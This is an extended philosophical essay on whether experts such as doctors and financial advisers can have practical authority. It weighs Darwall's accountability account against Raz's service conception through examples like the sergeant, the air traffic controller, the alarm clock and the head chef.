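An example from Darwall's own earlier work suggests that this is too strong. Darwall imagined a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet, and who might think that the norm against it gives him preemptive reasons, but who denies that anyone, including God, may demand that he comply. According to Darwall, this man cannot consistently think that he is morally obligated to avoid people's feet, or that they have a right to it. But Darwall did not say that the man's view of the norm was incoherent.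 So it seems people can at least conceive of preemptive reasons without accountability. A client who always follows her adviser because she can't tell when he is wrong may well have a reason like this.

The slogan is more plausible if it covers only the reasons that people create by exercising authority. But then Darwall can't use it to refute Raz without first showing that authority requires accountability, which is what they disagree about.

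Darwall also separates advice from demands in another way, using medication as his example. You can tell someone, "Trust me, this really is a good reason", even if she will never be able to see why the medicine is good for her, because its benefits do not depend on her seeing it. But if you hold her responsible for taking it, you must suppose that she can recognise the reasons and the authority behind your demand. Darwall concludes that second-personal reasons exist only where the people they apply to can reasonably be expected to accept them.

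This need not rule out the doctor, even though patients need a doctor's expertise most when they cannot follow the science. The private doesn't have to see any point in the push-ups, only that the sergeant is entitled to order them. Similarly, the patient would only have to see that her doctor was in a position to direct her, and she might be able to see that if it were true. Darwall's contrast shows that giving good advice is different from making a demand, but it leaves open whether a doctor could ever be in a position to make a demand.

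He also holds that reasons for belief are never fundamentally second-personal. *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014) challenges this, arguing that we should either accept both authority over belief and authority over action or reject both, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them. If that is right, a doctor may have some standing to complain when a patient refuses to take her word for a diagnosis. But that complaint wouldn't apply to a patient who believes everything the doctor says and still doesn't take the tablets.

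### The wronged person and everyone else

So far, "standing to hold to account" has covered two things, which Darwall (2013) separates in *Bipolar Obligation* with the example of a promise. Suppose a friend has promised to drive you to the airport. You can insist that she do it, or release her from the promise. If she fails to turn up, you can claim an apology, and you can forgive her. Your neighbour, who heard about the promise, can do none of these things. Darwall calls your standing to do them "individual authority". He thinks your neighbour still has "representative authority", as a member of the moral community, to blame your friend if she broke her promise without an excuse. You and your friend have this authority too, and she exercises it when she feels guilty.

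Darwall finds the same division in the law. He reminded Marshall that the People of the State of California brought the murder case against O. J. Simpson, while the estate of Nicole Brown Simpson and the parents of Ronald Goldman brought the civil case. People may also have duties that they do not owe to anyone in particular. Darwall suggests a duty not to destroy beautiful things wantonly, though his account does not depend on whether it exists.

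Representative authority is very easy to get. If a bus driver ignores her blood pressure, her doctor may blame her for endangering the passengers, but so may anyone else. The doctor doesn't need to be an authority to do this, and the driver already had a duty to her passengers before anyone blamed her for neglecting it.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace also objects to Darwall that a sergeant creates a reason by giving an order, but people who blame a wrongdoer don't create the moral demand she failed to meet. Wallace therefore doubts that blame involves an authority to make demands. He suggests that second-personal reasons belong only with the duties people owe to particular others. Darwall replies that if you wrong a particular person, then, other things equal, you also do something simply wrong, for which you answer to everyone. He concludes that the wronged person's individual authority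 depends on the representative authority everyone shares, and that both are forms of a more general standing to hold people to account.

Even if Darwall is right about how the two kinds of duty are related, Wallace's observation about the sergeant still matters. The standing to blame people for breaking duties they already have is different from the power to give them new ones.

### Raz's reply

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, centred his answer to Darwall on this difference. He said he was explaining the authority that governments claim over their subjects and parents over their children, not offering part of a general theory of rights and duties. As Star and Delmas report it, he took Darwall to be writing about permissions to demand that people perform duties they already have, or compensate others for failing to perform them. His own subject was the power to impose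 new duties, and he denied that this power includes standing to hold people to account.

Ordinary cases give him some support. A mother who tells her son to be home by nine gives him a duty he did not have before. Whether she may also punish him, or must leave that to his father, seems to be a separate matter that the family could settle either way.

Raz was willing to consider that his account might be incomplete. McBride quotes him as saying that its faults could be "sins of omission", and that it might need a further claim, such as that only second-personal reasons can be duties. But Raz did not think that adding such a claim would improve the account. In the abstract of his reply, he said that Darwall's critique reached well beyond authority, because it challenged Raz's view of how values provide reasons.

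Star and Delmas think that Raz and Darwall really disagree and are not merely using the word "authority" for different things. Raz claims to be explaining the ordinary concept of authority, and Darwall confirmed to Star and Delmas by email that he is too.

Raz's reply depends on his view that a duty combines a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which displaces certain considerations against doing it. Owens agrees that duties exclude considerations, but objects that this leaves out their connection with blame. He suspects that requests and expert advice exclude considerations too, since someone who asks you for a favour doesn't mean you to weigh up everything that counts against it. If so, Raz cannot distinguish a duty from a good reason to go along with a request or advice by exclusion alone. In *What Are Moral Reasons?*, Darwall (2017) likewise argues that duty cannot be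 analysed in terms of moral reasons alone, because duty has a conceptual connection to accountability that those reasons lack.

If we accept Raz's account of duty anyway, a client whose adviser passes his test could have a duty to buy a particular fund even if no one, including the adviser, could ever reproach her for buying a different one. Few people would call that a duty. Darwall objected, in a passage McBride quotes, that the normal justification thesis does not entail any obligation to obey, at least as we ordinarily understand obligations, and this seems correct. Raz is right that the power to impose duties differs from permission to enforce them. But he still needs to show that people who pass his test can impose duties, and he can show this only by using "duty" in a sense that leaves out blame.

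### Whom do people owe obedience to?

Even when someone's directive creates a duty, people may not owe that duty to her. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks they do, and that a legitimate authority has a right to obedience. Owens disagrees. Citing Max Weber and David Enoch, he says an authority may have the power to issue binding commands without having a right to obedience. His definition of a command leaves open whether someone who disobeys wrongs the authority, somebody else, or no one in particular.

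Darwall's remarks about promises suggest a way to test this. A person to whom you owe something can release you from it at her discretion. Suppose a police officer at a crash is sending all traffic down a side road. She can change her instructions if the main road clears, but she can't let her brother through just because she is fond of him. This suggests that drivers don't owe her their obedience in the way that a friend who promised you a lift owes it to you. They owe it to the other people on the road, or perhaps they have a duty to comply that they owe to no one in particular.

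Darwall describes a moral theory that would explain how this could be so. Rule consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally followed. The most useful rules will often give particular people the job of making demands, as the rules of promising do. Everyone then has a moral duty to follow the rules, but doesn't ultimately owe that duty to the people the rules put in charge. Darwall thinks that rule consequentialists cannot account for genuine duties to particular people. That objection may be fair when applied to promises, but it is much less serious when applied to traffic police.

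Owens connects authority with accountability in a different way. He thinks responsibility passes to the person who gives an order, as it did from the soldier to the officer, and he uses this to distinguish employees from independent contractors. If you employ a chauffeur, you may change the route halfway home, and if he takes the route you ordered, you answer for it. If you hire a cab, you and the driver agree on a destination, and after that you cannot give him orders. He is keeping a promise to you, and he answers for the trip himself. On this view, whoever directs people must answer for the results, whether or not she may call them to account when they disobey.

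### Does the director need the standing, or does someone else?

Darwall's definition of practical authority implies that the person who directs you must have standing to hold you to account. A weaker view is that someone must have that standing, but not necessarily the person who directs you. Raz's view implies that nobody needs to have it.

Someone can have standing to hold others to account without being able to enforce a demand. A pilot who flees abroad after ignoring an instruction is still answerable for what she did. According to Star and Delmas, Darwall doesn't think the power to enforce a demand is relevant, because a powerless person can have a valid claim on others.

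In a hypothetical, simplified air traffic control system, controllers work for a company that only issues instructions and records what pilots do. A public regulator reads the records, and only the regulator may suspend pilots' licences or require them to explain themselves. A controller tells a pilot to stay at 5,000 feet because another aircraft is about to cross above her. The pilot climbs to 6,000 feet anyway, without any excuse. Real systems are more complicated, but Darwall's thesis is about the concept of authority, so the example only has to be coherent.

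The controller seems to have had the right to direct the pilot, although he may not discipline her. Darwall could reply that discipline isn't the only way to hold her to account, since the controller may also be furious with her and tell her so. But the passengers may be furious with her too, and they have no right to set her altitude. If the controller's only standing is the representative authority that everybody has, that standing can't distinguish him from the passengers. And if the company forbade its controllers to reproach pilots, because arguments over the radio are dangerous, the pilot would still be just as bound by the controller's next instruction.

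Darwall might do better to say that the regulator holds the pilot to account on the controller's behalf. He says something similar about injured people, who under the rule of law must go through the courts and may not insist on compensation personally, although the claim still belongs to them. But an injured person can decide whether to sue or drop the matter, whereas the controller has no say in whether the regulator pursues the pilot, who may lose her licence even if the controller forgives her.

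One could also say that the controller and the regulator are parts of a single authority, such as the state, which both directs pilots and holds them to account. In some countries that may be the best description. But someone who says this has given up the claim that the individual who directs you must have standing to hold you to account, which is the claim that would settle the doctor's case.

Suppose instead that nobody may hold the pilot to account. There is no regulator, passengers and other pilots would have no grounds for reproaching her, and she would have no reason to feel guilty. She would still have an excellent reason to stay at 5,000 feet, since the controller can see the other aircraft on his screen and she can't see it from the cockpit. The reason might even be preemptive. But it is hard to see what we would add by saying that she also had a duty to stay there.

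Star and Delmas think that such a reason is enough for practical authority, which they regard as normative authority over action. They imagine shouting to a stranger that the ice is giving way under his feet. He may have no obligation to the person who shouts, but he ought to look out for the ice, and they think this makes the shout authoritative. It seems more natural to call it a warning. If the stranger knows that the ice is a metre thick, the shout gives him no reason to do anything, whereas a pilot who is fairly sure that the sky above her is clear must normally keep to her altitude until the controller changes the instruction. And if the stranger ignores a sound warning, he is reckless with his own life but has not disobeyed anybody.

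The most plausible view therefore seems to be the weaker one, that if someone's directive puts you under a duty, somebody must have standing to hold you to account for not complying. This conclusion relies on the connection Darwall and Owens draw between duty and blame. A reader who prefers Raz's account of duty can still say that nobody need have that standing. The requirement is also less demanding than it may sound. Darwall thinks the private must be able to hold himself responsible for obeying the sergeant, so a person could meet the requirement on her own if she would be right to feel guilty.

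If this is right, the fact that doctors can't penalise their patients doesn't by itself show that they lack authority, since the controller can't penalise pilots either. The relevant question is whether anyone may hold the patient to account for disobeying her doctor, which is easy to confuse with whether anyone may hold her to account for the harm she risks. The bus driver's employer may demand to know why she drove with dangerously high blood pressure. But she would be just as much to blame if no doctor had told her to take the tablets and she had learned of the danger from a monitor at home. She has to answer for putting the passengers at risk, and the doctor's instruction matters only as evidence that she knew about the risk. The pilot, by contrast, might have been free to climb if the controller had given her no instruction about her altitude.

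An adviser could be in the controller's position. Suppose a patient's contract with her insurer obliges her to follow any instruction that a particular doctor issues under it, and allows the insurer to reduce her cover if she doesn't. When this doctor instructs her under the contract to take some tablets, she acquires a duty to take them. She owes that duty to the insurer, and only the insurer may penalise her, but the doctor has still directed her. An ordinary patient has no such contract. If she has only herself to consider, no one may hold her to account for not taking the tablets, and her doctor doesn't put her under a duty by telling her to take them.

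## Do financial experts, cookery teachers and alarm clocks refute the service account?

Darwall also argues from examples of people, and in one case a machine, whose instructions we would do well to treat as binding but who seem to have no right to direct us. If he is right about even one example, passing Raz's test isn't enough for authority, whatever we think of second-personal reasons. Raz could have answered that he never said it was enough. McBride points out that Raz did repeat this denial in his reply to Darwall, but didn't rely on it.

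### The cookery class and the pension

Raz himself introduced the cookery example. A man taking a class in Chinese cookery decides to stop following his teacher's instructions. He would cook better if he treated them as binding, but few people would say that the teacher may demand this of him. According to Star and Delmas, Raz explained this by saying that making one's own decisions is plausibly an important part of living well. Someone taking an evening class may reasonably prefer to make his own decisions, even if he cooks worse as a result.

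Darwall then changed the example so that the man wants only to cook as well as possible. Darwall thinks the teacher still has no authority to demand compliance. But this change may not refute Raz's explanation. Raz treats reasons as facts, not wants, so it could matter that the man makes his own decisions even if he doesn't care about making them.

Darwall avoids this problem in his example of a retirement expert by making assumptions about his reasons instead of his wants. He assumes that he has self-interested reasons to save for retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or anyone else, and that he would act on those reasons better if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. The value of making his own choices doesn't outweigh this benefit, and he has no other sufficient reason to keep control. He also assumes that he would do better by treating the expert as entitled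 to tell him to invest than by treating her as a source of good advice. Even so, Darwall thinks she has no authority over him.

McBride thinks a key strength of this example is that people can accept it without accepting Darwall's theory. Raz himself had written that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey, and the expert's client doesn't seem to have such a duty.

### Raz's reply about the expert

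In the reply that McBride quotes, Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority over her client, but denies that she passes his test. She has epistemic authority instead. Because she is an expert, her client should believe her opinion that, if he invests in a pension fund, he should choose the one she names. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so he gains nothing more by treating her word as binding.

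McBride notes that Raz treats the financial expert's instruction as conditional. The expert tells her client which fund to choose if he invests in one at all. To tell him outright to invest, she would need to know much more about his life, such as whether he would do better to pay off his mortgage. Raz adds that even if she knew everything relevant and made no mistakes, she would not have authority over her client unless he could know this about her.

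McBride finds two principles behind the reply. The first, which he calls knowledge symmetry, is that an expert fails Raz's test on a question if her client knows the answer as well as she does once she has given her instruction. The second is that she has authority on that question only if her client is able to know that she knows better. Together, these principles seem to rule out authority based on expertise alone, because a client who can know that the expert knows better learns the answer as soon as she gives the instruction, and her advantage on that question disappears. The same thing happens with the next question he asks her.

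Star and Delmas see a related difficulty in deciding how much Raz should require people to know about an authority. If he requires too little, it seems implausible that she has authority over them at all, but if he requires too much, she is merely an expert.

McBride doesn't explain why the same reasoning doesn't deprive a legislature of authority over traffic. Once the legislature has told everyone to drive on the left, drivers know as well as the legislators do which side to use. But before the legislature chose a side, there was no correct answer for anyone to know. The expert's fund, by contrast, would have been the best choice even if she had never mentioned it. Raz's wording allows for this difference. He says that an instruction fails his test when the only reason to think it correct is that it represents an expert's view of what is good to do, and that view isn't based on the fact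 that she will give the instruction or has given it. So it is useful to ask of any instruction whether the same act would have been correct if nobody had issued it.

### A banned pill

A medicines regulator is a hard test for Raz's reply, because it seems to have authority and relies heavily on expertise. Suppose a regulator bans a sleeping pill after trials show that it causes liver failure in one in ten people who take it. The pill was just as dangerous before the ban. Anyone who hears of the ban and knows that the regulator is reliable now knows not to take the pill. If Raz's reply is right, the regulator's expertise gives it no authority over whether they take it.

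This result is easier to accept when applied to patients than to pharmacists. A pharmacist already had a duty not to poison her customers, and she learns from the regulator's ban that selling this pill would poison some of them. Most people would say that the ban itself also gives her a duty not to sell it.

The two duties require different things if she knows something the regulator doesn't. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise", meaning special information about a particular application of a law, which someone may have without being an expert in the field. For example, the pharmacist might know that the harm came from a contaminated ingredient at one factory, and that her own stock came from another. If the ban were only evidence of danger, she could set it aside and sell her stock. But it seems she should tell the regulator what she knows and keep the pills off the shelves until it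 changes the ban.

Raz can explain this, because he thinks expertise can be relevant to practical authority. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter 2019) quotes him as saying that it is relevant "only when it is mixed with other considerations", such as the need to coordinate people or to fix a vague boundary. Pharmacists need a common rule, because customers and doctors couldn't rely on what pharmacies sold if each pharmacist made her own exceptions. And if the sleeping pill harmed one person in 50,000, there might be no exact answer to whether that was too much risk until somebody set a limit. The regulator would then have authority because people need a common rule, and it would use its expertise to choose a good one.

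Where to draw the line may not be a question for experts. Toxicologists can estimate how many people the pill will harm but may have no special skill in judging how many is too many for the sake of better sleep. Peter argues that expertise cannot justify a directive when people have good reason to dispute what the experts say. She thinks authority can then rest on mutual accountability, as when two people who disagree appoint an arbitrator and hold themselves to the result. If she is right, the regulator's authority over borderline pills comes more from a procedure that people can accept than from what the regulator knows.

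Raz ended his list of considerations with "and the like", so he did not limit authority to coordination and vague boundaries. But he needs a principle for deciding what else belongs on the list. Peter finds one in David Enoch's distinction between two ways of giving people reasons. If you remind someone that it is her grandmother's birthday, you point out a reason to call that she already had. If you step onto a pedestrian crossing, you trigger a reason for drivers to stop, because they already had reason to stop if anybody started to cross. Peter argues that expertise can ground authority when the expert's directive triggers a reason in this way. The retirement expert's directive doesn't, because Peter thinks people have no general reason to follow expert advice whenever they receive it.

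This explains why the legislature and the retirement expert differ, but it can't fully explain authority. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives drivers a reason to stop without having any authority over them. She has changed the facts they must respond to, as a fallen tree would. A directive from someone with practical authority is supposed to bind people because that person issued it, and someone can trigger a reason to act without binding people in this way.

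Raz's reply also limits his own argument that a client does best by always following a more reliable adviser. That argument didn't depend on coordination or vague boundaries. To be consistent, Raz must now say that it shows only how the client should form her beliefs about what to do. He does think that expertise can be preemptive in this way. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes him as saying that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it preempt their own assessment of the evidence.

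McMyler doubts that Raz's theory allows for preemptive reasons for belief. On Raz's account, a preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and acting or not acting on a reason is itself an action. McMyler finds no such further action in the case of belief. Even if McMyler is right, Raz could keep nearly all of his reply to Darwall by saying that an expert's opinion is often such good evidence that a layperson's own assessment adds nothing to it.

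### Nothing to eat after midnight

Many professional instructions combine expertise with a choice that somebody has to make. In an invented example, a surgeon tells a patient to eat nothing after midnight before an operation at ten in the morning. Six hours without food is enough to make the anaesthetic safe, so the patient could eat until four. But the hospital may bring any patient's operation forward to six if another patient cancels, and a patient must stop eating by midnight to be ready by then.

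The surgeon's judgment that patients need six hours without food is like the expert's judgment about funds. It would be true even if she had never mentioned it, and a patient who believes her knows it too. If the patient were the only person having an operation that day, and the time of the operation could not change, the instruction would contain only that judgment. Under Raz's reply, the surgeon would then be an adviser, however firmly she spoke.

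The midnight limit is different because the hospital could have chosen another hour. If the earliest it might operate were seven, the limit would be one o'clock. It chose six, so it needs every patient to be ready by then. A patient who eats toast at two will probably come to no harm, since her operation will probably take place at ten, but if the hospital wants to bring her forward to six, it won't be able to, and the operating theatre will be left empty. The six-hour period also involves some choice, because stomachs empty at different speeds and food doesn't become dangerous at a particular minute.

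So Raz's reply allows for authority over the exact hour, within limits. If the surgeon had said eleven to fit a different schedule, the patient would have had similar reason to stop at eleven, but she would have had no reason to obey an instruction to eat nothing for a week. An anaesthetist having an operation herself could check the medical judgment, but still couldn't work out the hour without knowing what the hospital had decided.

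It is less clear that this authority belongs to the surgeon. If a theatre manager sets the schedule, the surgeon may only be passing on the manager's decision along with her own medical advice, which a leaflet could also do. The patient couldn't tell from "nothing to eat after midnight" how much was advice, how much was a directive, or whose directive it was.

### People who know better and still don't act

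A more serious weakness of the knowledge symmetry principle is that people often fail to do what they know they should. They might therefore comply better with their reasons by deferring to someone who knows no more than they do, which McBride takes Raz to deny. For example, the man who was too frightened to go to hospital believed everything his doctor told him, and he might have gone if he had treated her word as an order.

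Darwall's expert could have a client with a similar problem. He believes her when she tells him which fund to buy, but every month he spends the money he had meant to invest. He would save more if he thought he had to obey her. This would explain Darwall's assumption that the client does better by treating the expert as an authority than as an adviser. He knows as well as she does what he should do, but he would comply better with his reasons by accepting her directives as binding.

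Raz could insist that only superior knowledge counts, but this would make parental authority harder for him to explain. Suppose a mother tells her five-year-old not to touch a hot stove, and he believes her when she says it will burn him. There is no need for coordination and no vague boundary to fix. If equal knowledge deprived the mother of authority, she would lose it over the stove as soon as her child believed her. She seems to keep it, and Raz's test can explain why if the test is about compliance rather than knowledge, because small children often do things they know will hurt. But then the financial expert also passes the test with her spendthrift client.

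Raz can use the independence condition to distinguish the two cases. It matters that adults run their own finances, even if they run them badly, whereas a five-year-old loses little by not deciding whether to touch a stove. Darwall stipulated that the value of choosing for himself did not outweigh the benefit of obeying the expert, but readers may find this hard to absorb. They may still picture an ordinary adult who is entitled to manage his own savings, and deny the expert authority for that reason. This is a fair defence against the pension example, but it is much weaker where the choice hardly matters, such as whether to get up at seven or half past.

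### The alarm clock and the person who replaces it

Darwall uses such a choice in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. As Star and Delmas describe the example, he imagines an alarm clock with an authoritative recorded voice that orders him to get out of bed. It may be desirable for him to treat the recording as a binding order. But he claims that the recording gives him no preemptive reason to get up, that the clock has no authority over him, and that nobody can blame him if he doesn't comply.

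Raz's reply about the expert doesn't help with the alarm clock, because superior knowledge plays no part there. The sleeper already knows that he ought to get up, but he would get up more reliably if he treated the clock's recording as an order.

A follower of Raz can say instead that a clock doesn't issue directives, because a directive includes a claim to bind its recipient and a clock can't claim anything. McMyler reaches a similar conclusion from Raz's definition of a normative power. Roughly, this is a power to change what people have reason or a duty to do through an act that people generally perform only when they want to make that change. McMyler gives the example of a satellite navigation device, which may give a driver a preemptive reason to take the next exit. The driver relies on the device but doesn't obey it, because she isn't subjecting her will to anyone else's.

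McMyler also sees that this is awkward for Raz, because if authority is justified by helping people act on their reasons, it is unclear why the help has to come from a person. Raz's definition excludes the alarm clock, but his justification of authority gives no reason to exclude it.

Darwall may be too quick to deny that the sleeper has a preemptive reason. According to McMyler, Raz thinks that people's own decisions can provide such reasons, as promises and rules do. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, also says that Raz used exclusionary reasons to explain many things, including decisions, vows and deference to expert advice. If the sleeper decided last night to get up at seven, that decision may give him a reason not to reconsider when he is warm and half awake. The clock then only tells him that it is seven and has no authority over him. His decision would also explain why he might feel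 that he had let himself down by staying in bed.

Darwall also imagines hiring a person to come to his bedside and give him what he calls an "authority experience". He thinks she has no more authority over him than the clock had. Unlike the clock, she can mean what she says and intend to put him under an obligation, so one can't object that she is incapable of issuing a directive.

McMyler suggests that people who obey an authority hand over some of the responsibility for what they do. That doesn't seem to happen when a sleeper hires a woman to wake him. If he has forgotten that it is Sunday and gets up at seven for no reason, he has only himself to blame for hiring her that day. He can also end the arrangement whenever he likes. If he told her the night before to ignore anything he says in the morning, she would be right to go on shouting when he asks her to leave, but she would be following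 his earlier instructions, so he would be the one in charge, if anyone was.

The person at the bedside is a better counterexample to Raz than the clock or the original retirement expert. She issues directives and claims that they bind the sleeper. He would comply better with his reasons if he accepted her directives as binding, and he loses little by not deciding for himself when to get up. If she still has no authority over him, Raz's two conditions aren't sufficient for authority. Raz had already conceded that other moral considerations sometimes matter, but the only thing that seems to be missing here is an entitlement to tell the sleeper what to do, which the conditions were supposed to provide.

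### Could a life coach have authority?

Star and Delmas answer Darwall in the opposite way to Raz's reply about the expert. They accept that the people in Darwall's examples pass Raz's test, and argue that such people can have practical authority. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. When the coach orders him to get out of bed at seven, they think the order binds him. If he stays in bed, nobody need blame him morally, but people can criticise him for acting against his own interests. They accuse Darwall of restricting practical authority to morality without good reason.

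Star and Delmas also explain why many people would side with Darwall. We rarely know what would most improve another adult's life, because we don't know all his preferences and are unsure what well-being consists in. So we may doubt that a cookery teacher could know enough to direct her student. Star and Delmas ask us to imagine that the teacher knows exactly what is best for her student, and that he has good grounds for accepting that she does. They think it would then be natural to call her an authority over him. If it were best for him to make his own choices, she would know this too, and could direct him to be himself.

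Their example makes it more plausible that the student ought to do what the teacher says. It gives less support to the claim that her instruction puts him under a duty, which is what practical authority has meant so far. People can criticise the man who stays in bed for being foolish, and perhaps for reopening a question he had paid a coach to settle. But they could criticise him in much the same way for ignoring his own resolution, and in that case nobody would conclude that he had disobeyed anyone.

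Star and Delmas can accept this because they use a broader conception of authority, which they call minimalist. They start by asking how people could be justifiably subject to directives from outside themselves, and they count facts as directives. If you see someone in pain, her pain directs you to help her, whether or not she says anything. On this view, practical authority need not involve one person's will being subject to another's, so Star and Delmas see no reason to deny that an alarm clock could have it. They acknowledge that this radically extends Raz's view, and they leave the full argument for another occasion.

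Star and Delmas support this approach by questioning Raz's contrast between authority over people and authority on a subject. Raz says experts on eighteenth-century farming have no authority over him, although he should accept what they say about farming. Star and Delmas reply that if he became interested in the subject, these experts would have authority over what he believed about it. A sergeant, too, has authority only over people in the right circumstances. They also think experts, like rulers, can have de facto authority without legitimate authority, as when creationist teachers shape what their followers believe about fossils.

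This makes a fair case for treating authority over belief and authority over action as parts of one subject. But the minimalist conception is so broad that it doesn't distinguish a patient whose doctor has given her good advice from a soldier whose officer has given him an order, since both have external reasons to act. The original puzzle was whether the doctor could do to the patient what the officer does to the soldier, and calling both of them authorities doesn't solve it.

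### The coach and the stranger

The life coach is also a questionable example because his client hired him. Any authority he has may come from a contract or promise, which Darwall's theory could easily explain. Star and Delmas test this by comparing him with a stranger who has collected very accurate information about you without your knowledge and gives you a directive that could change your life. The coach gives you a similar directive, based on equally accurate information that you hired him to collect. Many people would say that the stranger has no authority over you, even if they thought the coach did.

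Darwall could explain the difference by pointing out that you have a contract only with the coach. Star and Delmas think Raz could explain it equally well by saying that you have well-grounded trust only in the coach. You would normally have checked the coach's expertise before hiring him, but you have no reason to believe a stranger.

We can test this explanation by giving the stranger the same trust. Suppose he shows you his file, you confirm that it is accurate, and he proves that for ten years he has correctly predicted which of your choices you would regret. You now have better evidence of his reliability than most people have about a coach. When he tells you to leave your job, you would be unwise to ignore him, but he seems no more entitled to order you to resign than before you checked his record. Trust explains why you should take his advice seriously, but it doesn't seem to explain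 how he could have authority over you.

An ordinary coaching contract doesn't explain much more. It obliges the coach to turn up and give instructions, and the client to pay him. If the client stays in bed, he has wasted his money but hasn't broken the contract, and the coach can't complain as long as he gets his fee. It would be different if the client had promised the coach to get up whenever he was told to.

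## If expertise is not enough, what gives someone in a role the standing to direct?

Consent is the most familiar source of the standing to direct someone. A client who promises to get up whenever his coach tells him to gives the coach a standing that skill alone didn't provide. Philosophers have also looked for this standing in people's jobs, in the relationship between the two people, and in duties that one of them already has.

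Four cases help show what gives someone the standing to direct. A doctor tells a patient to take tablets for her blood pressure, and nobody else's safety depends on whether she takes them. A financial adviser tells a client which fund to buy with her own savings. A head chef tells a cook to serve the fish without its skin. A doctor tells a mother to give her four-year-old son antibiotics for a kidney infection. In each case, the person giving the instruction is the better judge of the matter and has a record to prove it. Yet most people would say that the chef may give orders and the financial adviser may not. They would probably hesitate to say whether the doctor may give orders to the mother.

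### Agreeing to take orders

According to Adams, an employer's authority rests on the duty that employees create by agreeing to the terms of their contract, not on some separate duty, such as a duty to be as productive as possible. So a cook under contract who thinks the fish is better with its skin on must still take it off if told to.

Raz gives consent only a secondary place. Adams thinks this is because Raz asks whether it would be sensible for the cook to defer. The cook's consent changes little there, since he should consent only if deferring is already sensible. But consent can change who has the right to decide. Adams compares this with property. It might be desirable for an interior designer to redecorate your home, but she may do it only if you let her.

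An adviser can acquire the same standing if a client hires him to direct her. Suppose a client knows that she sells in a panic whenever the market falls, and signs an agreement to trade only on her adviser's instructions for a year. She is bound to follow those instructions. Some agreements create no such duty. A patient who signs a consent form permits the surgeon to operate, but does not promise to follow the surgeon's instructions afterwards. A client who lets an adviser manage her portfolio gives him power over her money, which he can exercise without ordering her to do anything.

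The agreement to obey hardly binds the client if she can cancel it whenever she likes, because she could cancel it and sell her shares in the same minute. The cook can resign too, but he can't then go on serving the fish his own way. Requiring a month's notice would bind the client more tightly. There are also limits to what she can agree to. Adams thinks that people can make someone an authority over them even when doing so is imprudent, but that this person could not order them to commit murder, since nobody can waive other people's right to live.

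Consent fits the mother's case badly. If the doctor's standing depended on her agreement, a careless mother could avoid it by never agreeing, and her son would suffer for it. Consent doesn't fully explain the kitchen case either. The cook signed his contract with the restaurant two years ago, and the head chef arrived last week. He never agreed to obey her in particular, but he has to because she now holds the job.

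### Authority that comes with a job

In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz (2010) centres his account on the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent. He reads the service conception as a theory of what authority is for, and objects that authority has no characteristic function. Even if it had one, he argues, being able to perform it would not be enough to give anyone authority. He thinks that to justify authority, we have to justify the practices to which these roles belong.

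Suppose a famous retired chef is eating at a restaurant, and the cook would serve better food if he followed her orders. If she walked into the kitchen and started giving them, he might be wise to listen, but she would have no standing to insist. On Hershovitz's view, this is because a customer has no role in the kitchen that includes giving orders. The patient's neighbour, a heart specialist, had no such role in the patient's life either.

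Skill may still matter to who gets the job. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) separates two claims that people often confuse when they discuss whether those who know best should rule. One is that people must obey experts because they are experts. The other is that experts should fill positions whose holders people must obey for some other reason. If a restaurant owner passes over a brilliant chef and appoints his nephew to run the kitchen, the chef may have a grievance, but the cooks still take their orders from the nephew.

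Viehoff adds that people can benefit from having a better person in a position even if they cannot find out that she is better. As long as the owner can judge chefs, the cook only has to know which of them is in charge. If authority were based on expertise alone, the cook would have to be able to find out who the expert was.

But what justifies the practice of having a head chef? If it's justified because kitchens run better with one, Hershovitz's proposal begins to look like the service conception applied to kitchens instead of cooks, and Darwall could repeat that the good effects of treating someone as an authority don't make her one. If it's justified because cooks agree to work under a head chef, then consent explains her authority after all. This is a serious problem, but perhaps not a fatal one, because a practice can have several things in its favour. Diners and waiters benefit when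 one person runs the kitchen, and a cook who can't bear it can leave. These facts may not be enough individually, but they don't depend on whether a particular cook would do better by following a particular chef.

People's acceptance of a practice isn't enough to give someone in a role the standing to direct. In *Functional and Existential Authorities*, Cyr (2015) draws on the sociologist Max Weber to argue that people often obey as members of a community, and that the legitimacy of legal authority may depend more on social roles than on acting for the right reasons. Raz says that soldiers are supposed to put their country above their personal interests, and Cyr objects that Raz doesn't explain why. Some kitchens expect a little of the same from their cooks. But on Cyr's reading, Weber counts rule as legitimate when the people under it accept the principles that support it, and people have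 accepted some terrible principles. Weber can therefore explain why the cook obeys, which is a matter of de facto authority, without showing that he ought to.

Existing practice gives doctors and financial advisers the job of advising. A practice that required patients to take whatever their doctors prescribed might lead to fewer strokes, but its defenders would have to justify it to the patients who would lose the final say over their own bodies, and fewer strokes alone would not be enough. With young children, existing practice usually leaves ordinary decisions about treatment to the parents, though a doctor or a court may step in if the parents neglect the child. So on this account the doctor normally advises the mother too.

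Fox-Decent (2014) tries to explain this standing by what people in such roles owe to others. A fiduciary is someone who must use a power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. Critics object that Raz can't explain the special standing of authorities to impose duties. Fox-Decent replies that he could if authorities were fiduciaries, with a duty to issue only directives that respect the reasons for giving them their power. This seems a good account of how an authority should behave, but it is less convincing as an account of where her authority comes from, because a duty to use a power well presupposes that she has the power. An adviser who manages a client's savings may owe her strict loyalty, but this gives her a claim against him and doesn't entitle him to direct her.

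### Experts and equals

Estlund's objection to rule by experts amounts to a question: you may be right, but who made you boss? Trejo-Mathys explains in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that Estlund grants that there are truths about what ought to happen in politics and that some people know them better than others. He still denies that their knowledge gives them the authority to make laws.

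An expert and the people she wants to direct start out as equals. Adams also treats equality as the default, so any relationship in which one person gives another orders needs a special justification. Superior knowledge doesn't obviously provide one. Viehoff considers whether experts might simply deserve obedience, but can't see what the argument would be. Respect for experts might require people to listen to them carefully or reward them with trophies, which people can do without obeying them.

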